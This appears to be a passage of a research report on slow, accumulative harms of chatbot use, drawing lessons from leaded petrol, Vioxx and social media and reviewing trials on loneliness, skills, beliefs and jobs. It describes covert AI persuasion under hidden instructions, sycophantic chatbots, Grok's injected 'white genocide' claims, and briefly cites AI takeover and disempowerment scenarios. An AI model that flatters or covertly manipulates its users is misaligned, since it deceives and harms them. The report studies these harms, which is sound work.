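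Society can forget alternatives too. Needleman and Gee include the historian Bill Kovarik's account of alcohol blends, which also prevented knocking. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who later promoted leaded petrol, drove to an engineering meeting in a car running on a 30% alcohol blend and praised the fuel's advantages. By 1925 he and his boss were denying that any alternative to lead existed. When a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began studying alcohol fuel in 1974, he didn't know anyone had studied it before.

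Losing alternatives makes other harms harder to undo, which is the later stage of Collingridge's dilemma. In *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, Paz (2025) argues similarly that regulation of AI markets that might work early can fail once companies and institutions have organized themselves around the technology. His argument is theoretical, and the petrol case is better evidence for it than anything yet known about AI.

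### Effects that need wide adoption

A product can help its first users and cause harm once everybody has it. The first applicants to write cover letters with a chatbot may get more interviews. Once nearly all applicants do so, employers learn very little from the letters and may rely more on personal contacts. Applicants without contacts are then worse off than before, whether or not they use a chatbot. An early trial that gave the chatbot to a few applicants would have shown only the benefit.

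The value and harm of social media both depend on who else uses it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American college students about giving up TikTok for four weeks. On average, the students wanted $59 to leave on their own, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to leave. Many people may therefore keep using a product they wish did not exist.

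Facebook's staggered rollout gave researchers an unusual chance to measure such group effects. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread from campus to campus, and admitted the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had received Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job by the paper's estimate. Because whole campuses gained access together, the comparison included the effects of students' friends joining.

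Critics question how far the result applies to social media today. Facebook had no smartphone app at the time, and for most of the rollout it had no news feed. The participants were college students, while most current concern is about younger teenagers. The students reported their own symptoms, and Facebook might have made them more willing to report distress. The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in *Nature* in 2024 that research on young people more generally had found small, inconsistent or no associations between social media use and mental health, and that those who already had mental health problems might use social media more.

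American paediatricians warned of "Facebook depression" in 2011. Fourteen years later, Australia banned social media accounts for children under 16 while researchers were still arguing about cause and effect. By then researchers could no longer repeat the campus comparison, because hardly any comparable group of young people had grown up without social media.

### Many institutions using the same model

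A harm can also appear late because institutions adopt the same system one after another. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable applicant is about 1 in 10 million. If they gradually switch to a shared AI model that also wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants and always makes the same decision about a given person, that chance rises to 20% once all ten have switched.

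| Employers using the shared model | Chance that all ten wrongly reject a suitable applicant |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million |
| 5 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 125 |
| 10 | 1 in 5 |

No employer's error rate has changed, so an audit of any one of them would find nothing new. Most of the harm appears when the last two employers switch, perhaps years after the first. Real employers would differ more, since they fill different jobs and may adjust the model. But any overlap in their mistakes increases the chance that all of them reject the same person.

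### Harm that looks like something else

Vioxx shows that a serious harm can go unrecognised even when it begins fairly soon. Merck started selling the painkiller in the United States in 1999, mainly for arthritis. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 patients found several times as many heart attacks among those taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected its users' hearts. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether this was true.

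A later trial did include a placebo group. Patients on Vioxx had 1.5 heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 100 people a year, compared with 0.78 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. Researchers led by David Graham of the US drug regulator later estimated that it caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Individual doctors had little chance of noticing the increase. A doctor with 100 patients on Vioxx would have seen one or two such events a year instead of about one, mostly in older people who were already at risk. In the DES case, a few cancers stood out because the disease was so rare in young women. Vioxx probably harmed far more people, but the events it caused were already common.

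The researchers first reported that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months, but a correction in 2006 withdrew that claim. At least part of the delay may therefore have been in recognising the harm rather than in its onset.

It will usually be hard to tell whether an AI system caused a harm, because problems such as loneliness, poor judgement and weak writing existed before chatbots. Li and colleagues point out that if someone becomes more isolated while using an AI assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both. Knowing whether the isolation or the use came first doesn't show that one caused the other, because something else may have caused both.

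### How many people a study needs

Small effects take large studies to detect. Researchers often express the size of an effect, d, in standard deviations, so a five-point fall on an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15 is an effect of 0.33. A trial that compares two equal groups needs about

n = 16/d²

people in each group. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false finding if there is none. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance.

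Suppose a chatbot gradually weakens its users' ability to solve problems alone, by 0.02 standard deviations a month:

| Months of use | Effect in standard deviations | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 40,000 |
| 6 | 0.12 | about 1,100 |
| 12 | 0.24 | about 280 |
| 24 | 0.48 | about 70 |

Doubling the length of the study cuts the number of people needed by three-quarters, but a small study can detect the harm only once it is large. By the time 70 people per group are enough, the average user performs worse than about 68% of people who never used the chatbot.

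A company whose chatbot has a billion users could easily put 80,000 of them in a one-month trial. Measuring the right thing is harder. The company can count messages automatically, but to find out whether people can still solve problems alone, it has to test them without the chatbot.

If a university instead ran the one-month trial with 1,000 people per group, it would have about a 7% chance of a statistically significant result. Finding no significant effect would therefore be almost no evidence of safety. Grandjean warns in *Science for precautionary decision‑making* that people often describe such a study as negative and take it as evidence that the hazard is absent.

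### When everyone has been exposed

The formula requires one group that uses the product and another that doesn't, and the second group may be impossible to find once a product is everywhere. Robert Kehoe, the toxicologist who led the lead industry's research, first compared workers who handled the petrol additive with others at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and could not be very harmful. When critics objected, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead there too, partly because pollution had already reached them.

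The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this reasoning in 1965. He and his colleagues used old ice, mummies and deep-sea fish to study the world before modern pollution. They estimated that people with "normal" lead levels had about 600 times as much lead in their bodies as their pre-industrial ancestors.

Suppose that after two years everyone in the first group of a chatbot trial uses the chatbot, but so does 90% of the comparison group. The harm to users is as large as before, but the difference between the groups shrinks from 0.48 standard deviations to 0.048, so the study needs about 7,000 people per group instead of 70 to detect it.

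Studies also need more people when only a few users are vulnerable. If a chatbot harms 5% of users by half a standard deviation and has no effect on the rest, the average effect is 0.025 standard deviations. Detecting it would take 25,600 people per group. If researchers knew in advance who the vulnerable users were, they would need only 64 of them per group. Searching dozens of subgroups afterwards is a poor substitute, since some subgroups will appear to be harmed by chance.

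### Who has the data, and who wants to look

Leaded petrol took so long to study partly because the people best placed to investigate it had reasons not to. According to Needleman and Gee, the additive's manufacturer and General Motors conducted and paid for all the research on it for about 40 years after the 1926 committee report. Patterson lost research contracts after he refused the manufacturer's offer of support. More broadly, the European Environment Agency finds that regulators often depend on information that belongs to the companies whose products they assess.

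Even if it falsifies nothing, a company can delay the discovery of a harm by leaving a question unasked or keeping the answer to itself. In 2021, a former employee leaked documents showing that Facebook's researchers had asked teenage girls about Instagram, which the company owns. Among girls who already felt bad about their bodies, about a third said Instagram made the feeling worse. Facebook had not published the research. The answers did not prove that Instagram caused harm, but outside researchers could have used them to design better studies.

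Publicly funded research also neglects some hazards. The European Environment Agency reports that the European Union put only about 3% of a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology into studying possible hazards. Grandjean found that academics tend to study dangers they already know. Between 2000 and 2009, environmental journals published 8,926 articles covering lead, but only 352 in total covering thirteen widely produced chemicals that US regulators had singled out as lacking safety data. Researchers who choose familiar subjects can use existing equipment and publish faster.

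People can miss a harm even when they have good data on it. A satellite recorded severe ozone loss over Antarctica, but scientists doubted the readings and set them aside. Other scientists discovered the ozone hole in 1985 during an experiment with a different purpose.

### The trajectory neglect argument

Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for the way AI safety work underestimates harms that depend on a history of use, because it concentrates on dramatic catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. When an AI gives a dangerous answer, the company has a record it can use to reproduce the problem and assign a team to fix it. A gradual loss of confidence leaves no such record and has many possible causes, and to study it researchers have to decide what to measure, for how long and in whom.

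The main error to avoid is concluding that a system is safe for years of use because testers found no unacceptable answers in a sample. A test with several turns of conversation can lead to the same error if the graders look only at the last answer. The developer of a companion chatbot would need evidence about people who had used it repeatedly.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2025) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, manipulation, cyberattacks, economic disruption and loss of trust gradually weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence without any AI system attacking them. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's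 work and cooperation, and may serve them less well as AI removes that need.

Li and colleagues argue more modestly that accumulative harms should not be ignored just because they are hard to see. They do not claim that these harms are as severe as extinction. They also stress that a lasting change in a person may be good, since a useful assistant should make people more capable or less lonely. Researchers therefore have to say in advance which changes would count as harm.

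The argument is strongest as a criticism of weak evidence. It does not show that any particular slow harm is happening, and neither does the comparison with social media, whose effects are still disputed. Long studies are also expensive and could delay useful products. Li and colleagues reply that the evidence required should depend on how a system is used, so a tool for one isolated task would need much less study than a personal adviser that people consult for years.

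### Early warnings can be false

A society that acted on every early warning would waste money and lose useful products. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked into how often this happens. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as unnecessary regulation, and counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed with high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four qualified:

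- In 1971, US officials had farmers plant extra maize because they expected a crop disease to return.
- In 1976, the US government began vaccinating the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977, the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because of a mistaken fear that it caused cancer in people.
- US regulators were reluctant to allow the irradiation of food, which kills germs.

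About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Most of the others involved warnings that regulators had never acted on, risks that critics had defined too narrowly, or measures that reduced one risk while creating another.

The true share of false early warnings may be higher than 4 in 88. The definition excludes the discredited claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, because no regulator restricted the vaccine, although the scare led many British parents to leave their children unvaccinated. Unsettled cases could also turn out to be false alarms. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) first published the analysis in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that the criteria were questionable and that Hansen et al. had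 labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. The review is better evidence that critics exaggerate the number of false alarms than it is of the true rate.

A warning from a small, early study is especially likely to be false. Suppose researchers test a chatbot for 100 possible harms, of which 10 are real and grow by 0.02 standard deviations a month. After one month, with 1,000 people per group, they would expect to detect fewer than one real harm and get about two false alarms by chance, so roughly three-quarters of their warnings would be wrong. After two years, with only 70 people per group, they would expect to detect about eight real harms and still get about two false alarms. An early result from a small study is a reason to run a larger one before imposing a burdensome restriction.

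The swine flu case also suggests a way to prepare for a harm without fully committing to action. One government adviser proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Others thought it would then take too long to distribute. The government vaccinated about 40 million people, and the programme caused some deaths. Storing the vaccine would have avoided those deaths, but in a real epidemic far more people might have died because of the delay.

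### People adapt

The example of an effect that grows by 0.02 a month assumes that users never learn. But people may notice that they rely on a chatbot too much, teachers may change their assignments, and developers may fix the product. The effect might then level off or disappear, and a projection based on the first few months would be too high.

When people partly adapt to a harm, it can become smaller but harder to detect. If the effect stops growing after three months, at 0.06 standard deviations, a study will need about 4,400 people per group to detect it, no matter how long the study runs. A harm of that size may still matter if a billion people experience it.

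People also have to notice a problem before they can adapt to it. Parents could not see that lead was lowering their children's IQ by a few points, and changing their habits would not have removed it from the street. Someone who feels lonelier after months of using a companion chatbot can stop using it, but they may not connect the loneliness with the chatbot, or may turn to it for comfort.

### Old cases are chosen because they went wrong

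Famous disasters cannot show how often new products cause slow harm, because few people write histories of products that worried scientists but proved harmless. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that in every case in the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, people failed to act on a warning. The editors had invited industry representatives to suggest examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable.

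One of the agency's warnings now looks doubtful. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, the agency raised concerns about a possible link between mobile phones and cancers of the head. Hansen and Tickner classed the question as unsettled because studies of people were hard to evaluate, laboratory work had found effects on cells but their importance for health was unknown, and much research was still under way. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phone use and brain cancer, even among people who had used phones for more than a decade.

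The four cases are still useful for studying how delays happen. Kehoe's comparison groups were misleading regardless of what share of chemicals is dangerous, and a seven-month study could not have ruled out the effects of decades of exposure. The same kind of evidence also took years to gather for mobile phones, and it turned out to be reassuring. In 2005, short studies alone could not have shown whether phones would prove harmful, as leaded petrol had, or whether the concern was a false alarm.

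## What is known so far about the slow effects of AI use?

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so hardly anyone has used a chatbot of this kind for much more than four years. Most experiments on the effects have lasted only a few weeks. Researchers have looked for slow effects mainly on loneliness, skills, beliefs and jobs. Most of the effects they have measured are small, and some of the largest appeared immediately instead of building up.

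### Loneliness and emotional reliance

In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. A single survey cannot show whether AI made some of these people lonely or whether lonely people were more likely to try it.

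An experiment can separate the two if the researchers decide who uses the chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), researchers randomly assigned 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity affected their relationships. The chatbot users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. With fewer than 80 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or larger, so it rules out a large change in three weeks but not a modest one.

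Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI. Loneliness fell very slightly over the month, and so did socialising with other people. The trial had no comparison group of people who didn't use a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

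People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues allowed for their scores at the start. The associations were small, with coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4) and 0.10 for emotional dependence (on a scale from 1 to 5). Participants also chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may well talk more. The randomised comparisons gave mixed results. With time spent held constant, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less dependent on the chatbot.

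Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, changed the chatbot's behaviour instead, by altering the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1. They produced five versions, from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking". The warmer versions joked, simulated emotions and took a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

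The warmer versions made no measurable difference to health. The estimated effect on emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. The effect on social health was 0.04, which could be due to chance. Because the trial was so large, these results are much stronger evidence than Guingrich and Graziano's that a month of brief conversations has little effect on the average adult. People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the political conversations may have helped and the emotional ones had no effect, but those people were in a separate study, and Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign participants between the two.

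Participants' attachment to the chatbot changed over the month. On a 100-point scale of reliance on the chatbot, people who discussed emotional subjects scored 7 points higher than the others after one week and 10 points higher after four. The gap in how comfortable they felt sharing personal information more than doubled. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week in all groups, and faster with the warmer versions. But most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

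People also came to enjoy the warmer versions less. They rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues found that about 23% of participants felt sadder at each parting even though they liked the chatbot less, a pattern that resembles the early stages of dependency. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more person showed this pattern.

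It is unclear how much this attachment affects what people do. Guingrich and Graziano contacted their participants four weeks after the trial. Only 22% of the chatbot group had kept using Replika at all, while 62% of the other group had kept playing the word games. Kirk and colleagues let their participants say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time, and 44% did. People were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of conversations as after a single conversation, but this is a weak sign of dependency.

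Flattery may have a stronger effect than warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 participants, including one that lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, users of a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives. When people could choose a response style, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood. A company that relied on users' preferences would therefore tend to choose the style with the worse effect.

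All these trials gave people a chatbot to use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid people to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The 625 participants were Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

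Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group. An effect of that size would make the average person less lonely than about 54% of the comparison group, instead of 50%. People who gave up AI for two weeks also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from the chatbot. Their mood, wider wellbeing and time spent working did not change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group.

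The effect was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not depend on how much they used it each day. This pattern is consistent with AI slowly replacing small exchanges with other people. But early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways, and the researchers could not randomise how long people had already used ChatGPT. The participants also knew which group they were in. Those who abstained for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus, compared with less than $6 for one day. Of the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the others. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the missing answers, but an effect as small as 0.10 could still come partly from who dropped out or from what people thought the researchers hoped to find.

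The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing at the second survey. There was a small indirect link, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users at the second survey had lower wellbeing. Through this link, someone whose use was one standard deviation above average at the start would be about 0.03 standard deviations lower in wellbeing.

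Even that finding may overstate the harm, because Zhang and colleagues measured later use, time spent with other people and later wellbeing in the same survey. Unhappiness could therefore have led people to withdraw and chat more. The study also lost 63% of its original participants, many because they had left the recruitment website, and the researchers could only partly correct for this. Their year of observation therefore gives weaker evidence about cause than three or four weeks of randomised use.

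Some results are favourable. Li and colleagues, who argue that AI safety work neglects slow harms, cite research in which people felt less lonely just after talking to an AI companion. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' result, since a conversation with an AI can comfort someone that evening and still replace a phone call to a friend.

### Skills and learning

The best-known evidence that AI might erode existing skills comes from colonoscopy. Doctors performing colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres still did some colonoscopies without it, so the researchers could compare the doctors'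 unaided results before and after its introduction.

In the three months before the AI system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so the fall does not simply reflect beginners who never learned the skill.

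But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although randomised trials usually find that such systems raise detection. This suggests patients or working conditions may have changed, and if so, the loss of skill could be much smaller than 6 points. The study also covers only three months after the change, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have got worse, levelled off or recovered as they learned to work with the system.

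In education, researchers can randomly assign access to AI and then take it away for an exam. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In four 90-minute maths sessions, some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and the rest with only their books and notes. All the students then took an exam without any of these aids.

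| Students practised with | Practice score, relative to books and notes | Exam score without AI, relative to books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot designed to give hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The students with the ordinary chatbot had often asked it for the answer. The version that gave hints removed most of the harm, so the effect depends on the product's design as well as on whether students use AI. Even this version brought no measurable gain in the exam, despite much better practice scores. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots worked very well.

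Adults learning at work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they did not know. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. They also did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write the code.

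*Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) surveys the wider literature and finds both negative and positive results. In one study, people who wrote essays with a chatbot remembered less of what they had just written than people who wrote alone. In another, people who used AI tools more scored lower on tests of critical thinking, though weaker critical thinkers may simply use AI more. By contrast, students who tested themselves with AI-generated practice questions got higher marks in final exams, and Indonesian pupils who used an AI-based reading platform understood texts better than a comparison group.

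These favourable results mostly come from tools that make people practise, and the unfavourable ones from tools that do the work for them. Zhao and colleagues add a little evidence from everyday users, some of whom gave up AI for two weeks. On the day the abstinence ended, those people felt no more competent than the comparison group. Two weeks later they felt more competent by 0.18 standard deviations, though this does not show that they were more competent.

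A risk assessment also has to weigh lower unaided skill against better results with AI. Al-Refai and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists found 13.8% more breast cancers with AI than without it. If the system is always available and works well, patients gain even if the radiologists' own skill declines. They lose if the system fails, handles some kinds of cases badly, or makes mistakes that doctors need their own skill to notice.

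None of the randomised studies shows a loss of skill that builds up over time. Bastani and colleagues, and Shen and Tamkin, tested people soon after a session to measure what they had failed to learn during it. A student who misses one topic may catch up the following week, or may fall further behind because the next topic depends on it. To find out which happens, researchers would need to test the same students without AI several times over a year or more.

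### Beliefs

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, and users noticed at once. A more careful company might hope to change opinions through many small nudges that nobody notices. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether that would work.

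Researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states. Everyone first spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The rest used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

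| Treatment | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The figure of 1 percentage point has a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. The effect on the broader measure of attitudes was barely statistically significant. Opinions can therefore change a lot in one conversation but barely change over eight weeks.

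The effect was small partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not seen a mention, so Velez and colleagues added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested financial topics on the home page. Even then, 40% never saw one. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open attempt. For people who received at least one argument because of the hidden instructions, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations. That is less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the rarity of mentions alone does not explain the difference.

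The experiment can also be used to check directly whether small effects add up. Weekly surveys showed no clear upward trend. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion received 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest openings. The group with more openings changed its views no more than the other. The effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people who had a suitable conversation in the 24 hours before the final survey, but only 0.06 when the researchers included people whose last such conversation was up to a week earlier. These groups may differ in other ways, but the pattern looks more like fading than accumulation.

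A second test on the same platform measured fading more directly. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was biased in favour of social media for some of them. The biased chatbot moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. If the change always faded at that rate, about 16% of what remained would disappear each week. A chatbot that gave the same push every week would then never have more than about six times the effect of one push. Without fading, it would have 52 times the effect after a year.

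People in the covert persuasion group were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people but would also be easier to catch.

The experiment tested a low dose of one kind of persuasion. The participants knew they were in a study, and the researchers told the chatbot to be discreet and did not train the model specifically to persuade. Many Americans have no firm opinion on the topic, which should have made persuasion easier. A chatbot that people consult about politics every day might have more influence, and an effect of one percentage point could decide a close election. The experiment also provides little evidence about beliefs that come up in most conversations, such as a user's view of a partner or of their own abilities.

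Beliefs about AI itself are one example. Kirk and colleagues asked their participants whether AI systems are really conscious, feel emotions and experience pain. After a month of ordinary conversations with the warmer versions, people agreed about 5 points more, on a 100-point scale, than people who had used the colder ones, although most participants still thought that AI was not conscious. A single conversation had no significant effect a month later. This might mean that the belief changes only with repeated exposure, or that a single conversation changes it briefly and the change fades within the month.

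### Jobs for young workers

Employment data cover a longer period than any of the experiments, but researchers can't randomly assign AI to an economy. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, up to July 2025. The researchers ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. Software development and customer service ranked high, and jobs such as nursing aide ranked low.

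From late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its peak. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to do tasks for them, and did not appear where people mainly used it to help with their own work. Pay changed little.

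AI's effect on these workers is hard to isolate because other changes affected them around the same time. The US central bank began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, which hurt technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic. A tax change that took effect that year made American companies spread their deductions for software development over five years, which made developers more expensive to employ. Vacancies for developers were already falling before ChatGPT came out.

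Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tried to exclude such causes by comparing exposed and less exposed jobs within the same company. If higher interest rates made a company cut every type of job by a tenth, the comparison would show no difference. The method cannot exclude a cause that affects only some of a company's jobs, as the tax change did. But the pattern remained when they left out technology companies and computing jobs, so the tax change is unlikely to explain all of it.

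Other studies have found much smaller effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. By 2024, using chatbots had changed neither, and the data ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption in the American economy as a whole 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread.

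These results can all be correct. Workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so even a large fall in their employment would barely affect a national average. The Danish study mostly followed people who already had jobs, so it could miss the effect of companies keeping their staff but no longer hiring. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) supports that explanation. In data on 285,000 American companies, those that adopted generative AI then employed fewer junior staff than other companies, mainly because they hired fewer. Companies that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in other ways, so this evidence doesn't establish the cause either.

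The payroll gap widened over nearly three years, longer than any other sign of a growing effect in the four areas. Its cause is also the hardest to establish. If AI is responsible, the first harm is that some young people cannot find the work they trained for. A later harm could follow in the 2030s and 2040s, when companies need experienced staff but too few people have started in these jobs.

### How the studies compare with the harms people fear

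The trials of emotional effects lasted weeks but involved only a few hours of chatbot use per participant. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month. Guingrich and Graziano asked their participants for about three and a half hours in total. By comparison, a child who uses a chatbot for half an hour a day from age 8 will have used it for more than 1,800 hours by 18.

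| Effect | Longest period studied | Harm people fear | Evidence of accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to a chatbot | 4 weeks, randomised | Dependence over years | Shown over 4 weeks, partly because participants were about to lose access |
| Loneliness and wellbeing | 4 weeks, randomised; 1 year, observational | Isolation over years | Mostly tested and not found in new users; indirect signs in long-term users |
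| Skills | 3 months after AI arrived, observational | Decline over a career or a childhood | Not tested, although one-off losses are well supported |
| Political opinions | 8 weeks, randomised | Slow drift over years | Tested at a low dose and not found |
| Jobs for young workers | Nearly 3 years, observational | A shortage of experienced staff in 10 to 20 years | A growing gap, with a disputed cause |

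Even when researchers find a trend in a short study, extending it is risky. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants' average sadness at parting from the chatbot was near the middle of a 100-point scale. If it had kept rising by 2 points a week, the average participant would have reached the top of the scale in about six months, which is implausible. Part of the rise presumably happened because the chatbot was about to be taken away.

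The null results are also limited because they are averages. A month of brief conversations that did not make the average adult lonelier could still have harmed a minority. Guingrich and Graziano found no greater effect on the relationships of people who were already lonely or had mental health problems, but only 31 of their chatbot users were in that group. A larger gap is that the trials provide the least evidence about emotional reliance among young people, who will use these systems for longest. Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, as did Guingrich and Graziano, and the average participant in Fang and colleagues' trial was almost 40. The Gallup survey did include teenagers, but only at one point in time.

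## Which studies can find slow harms before a system reaches everyone?

The most direct way to learn how a year of use affects people is to have some people use a system for a year and compare them with similar people who don't. A company can do this before general release if it limits access, keeps a comparison group and decides in advance what result would stop it from expanding access. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues suggest drug trials as a model for such field tests.

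### How drug trials widen, and what they still miss

Drug makers usually test a new medicine on a few dozen volunteers in phase 1, up to a few hundred patients in phase 2, and hundreds or thousands in phase 3. If regulators approve it, phase 4 studies follow patients who take it in ordinary treatment.

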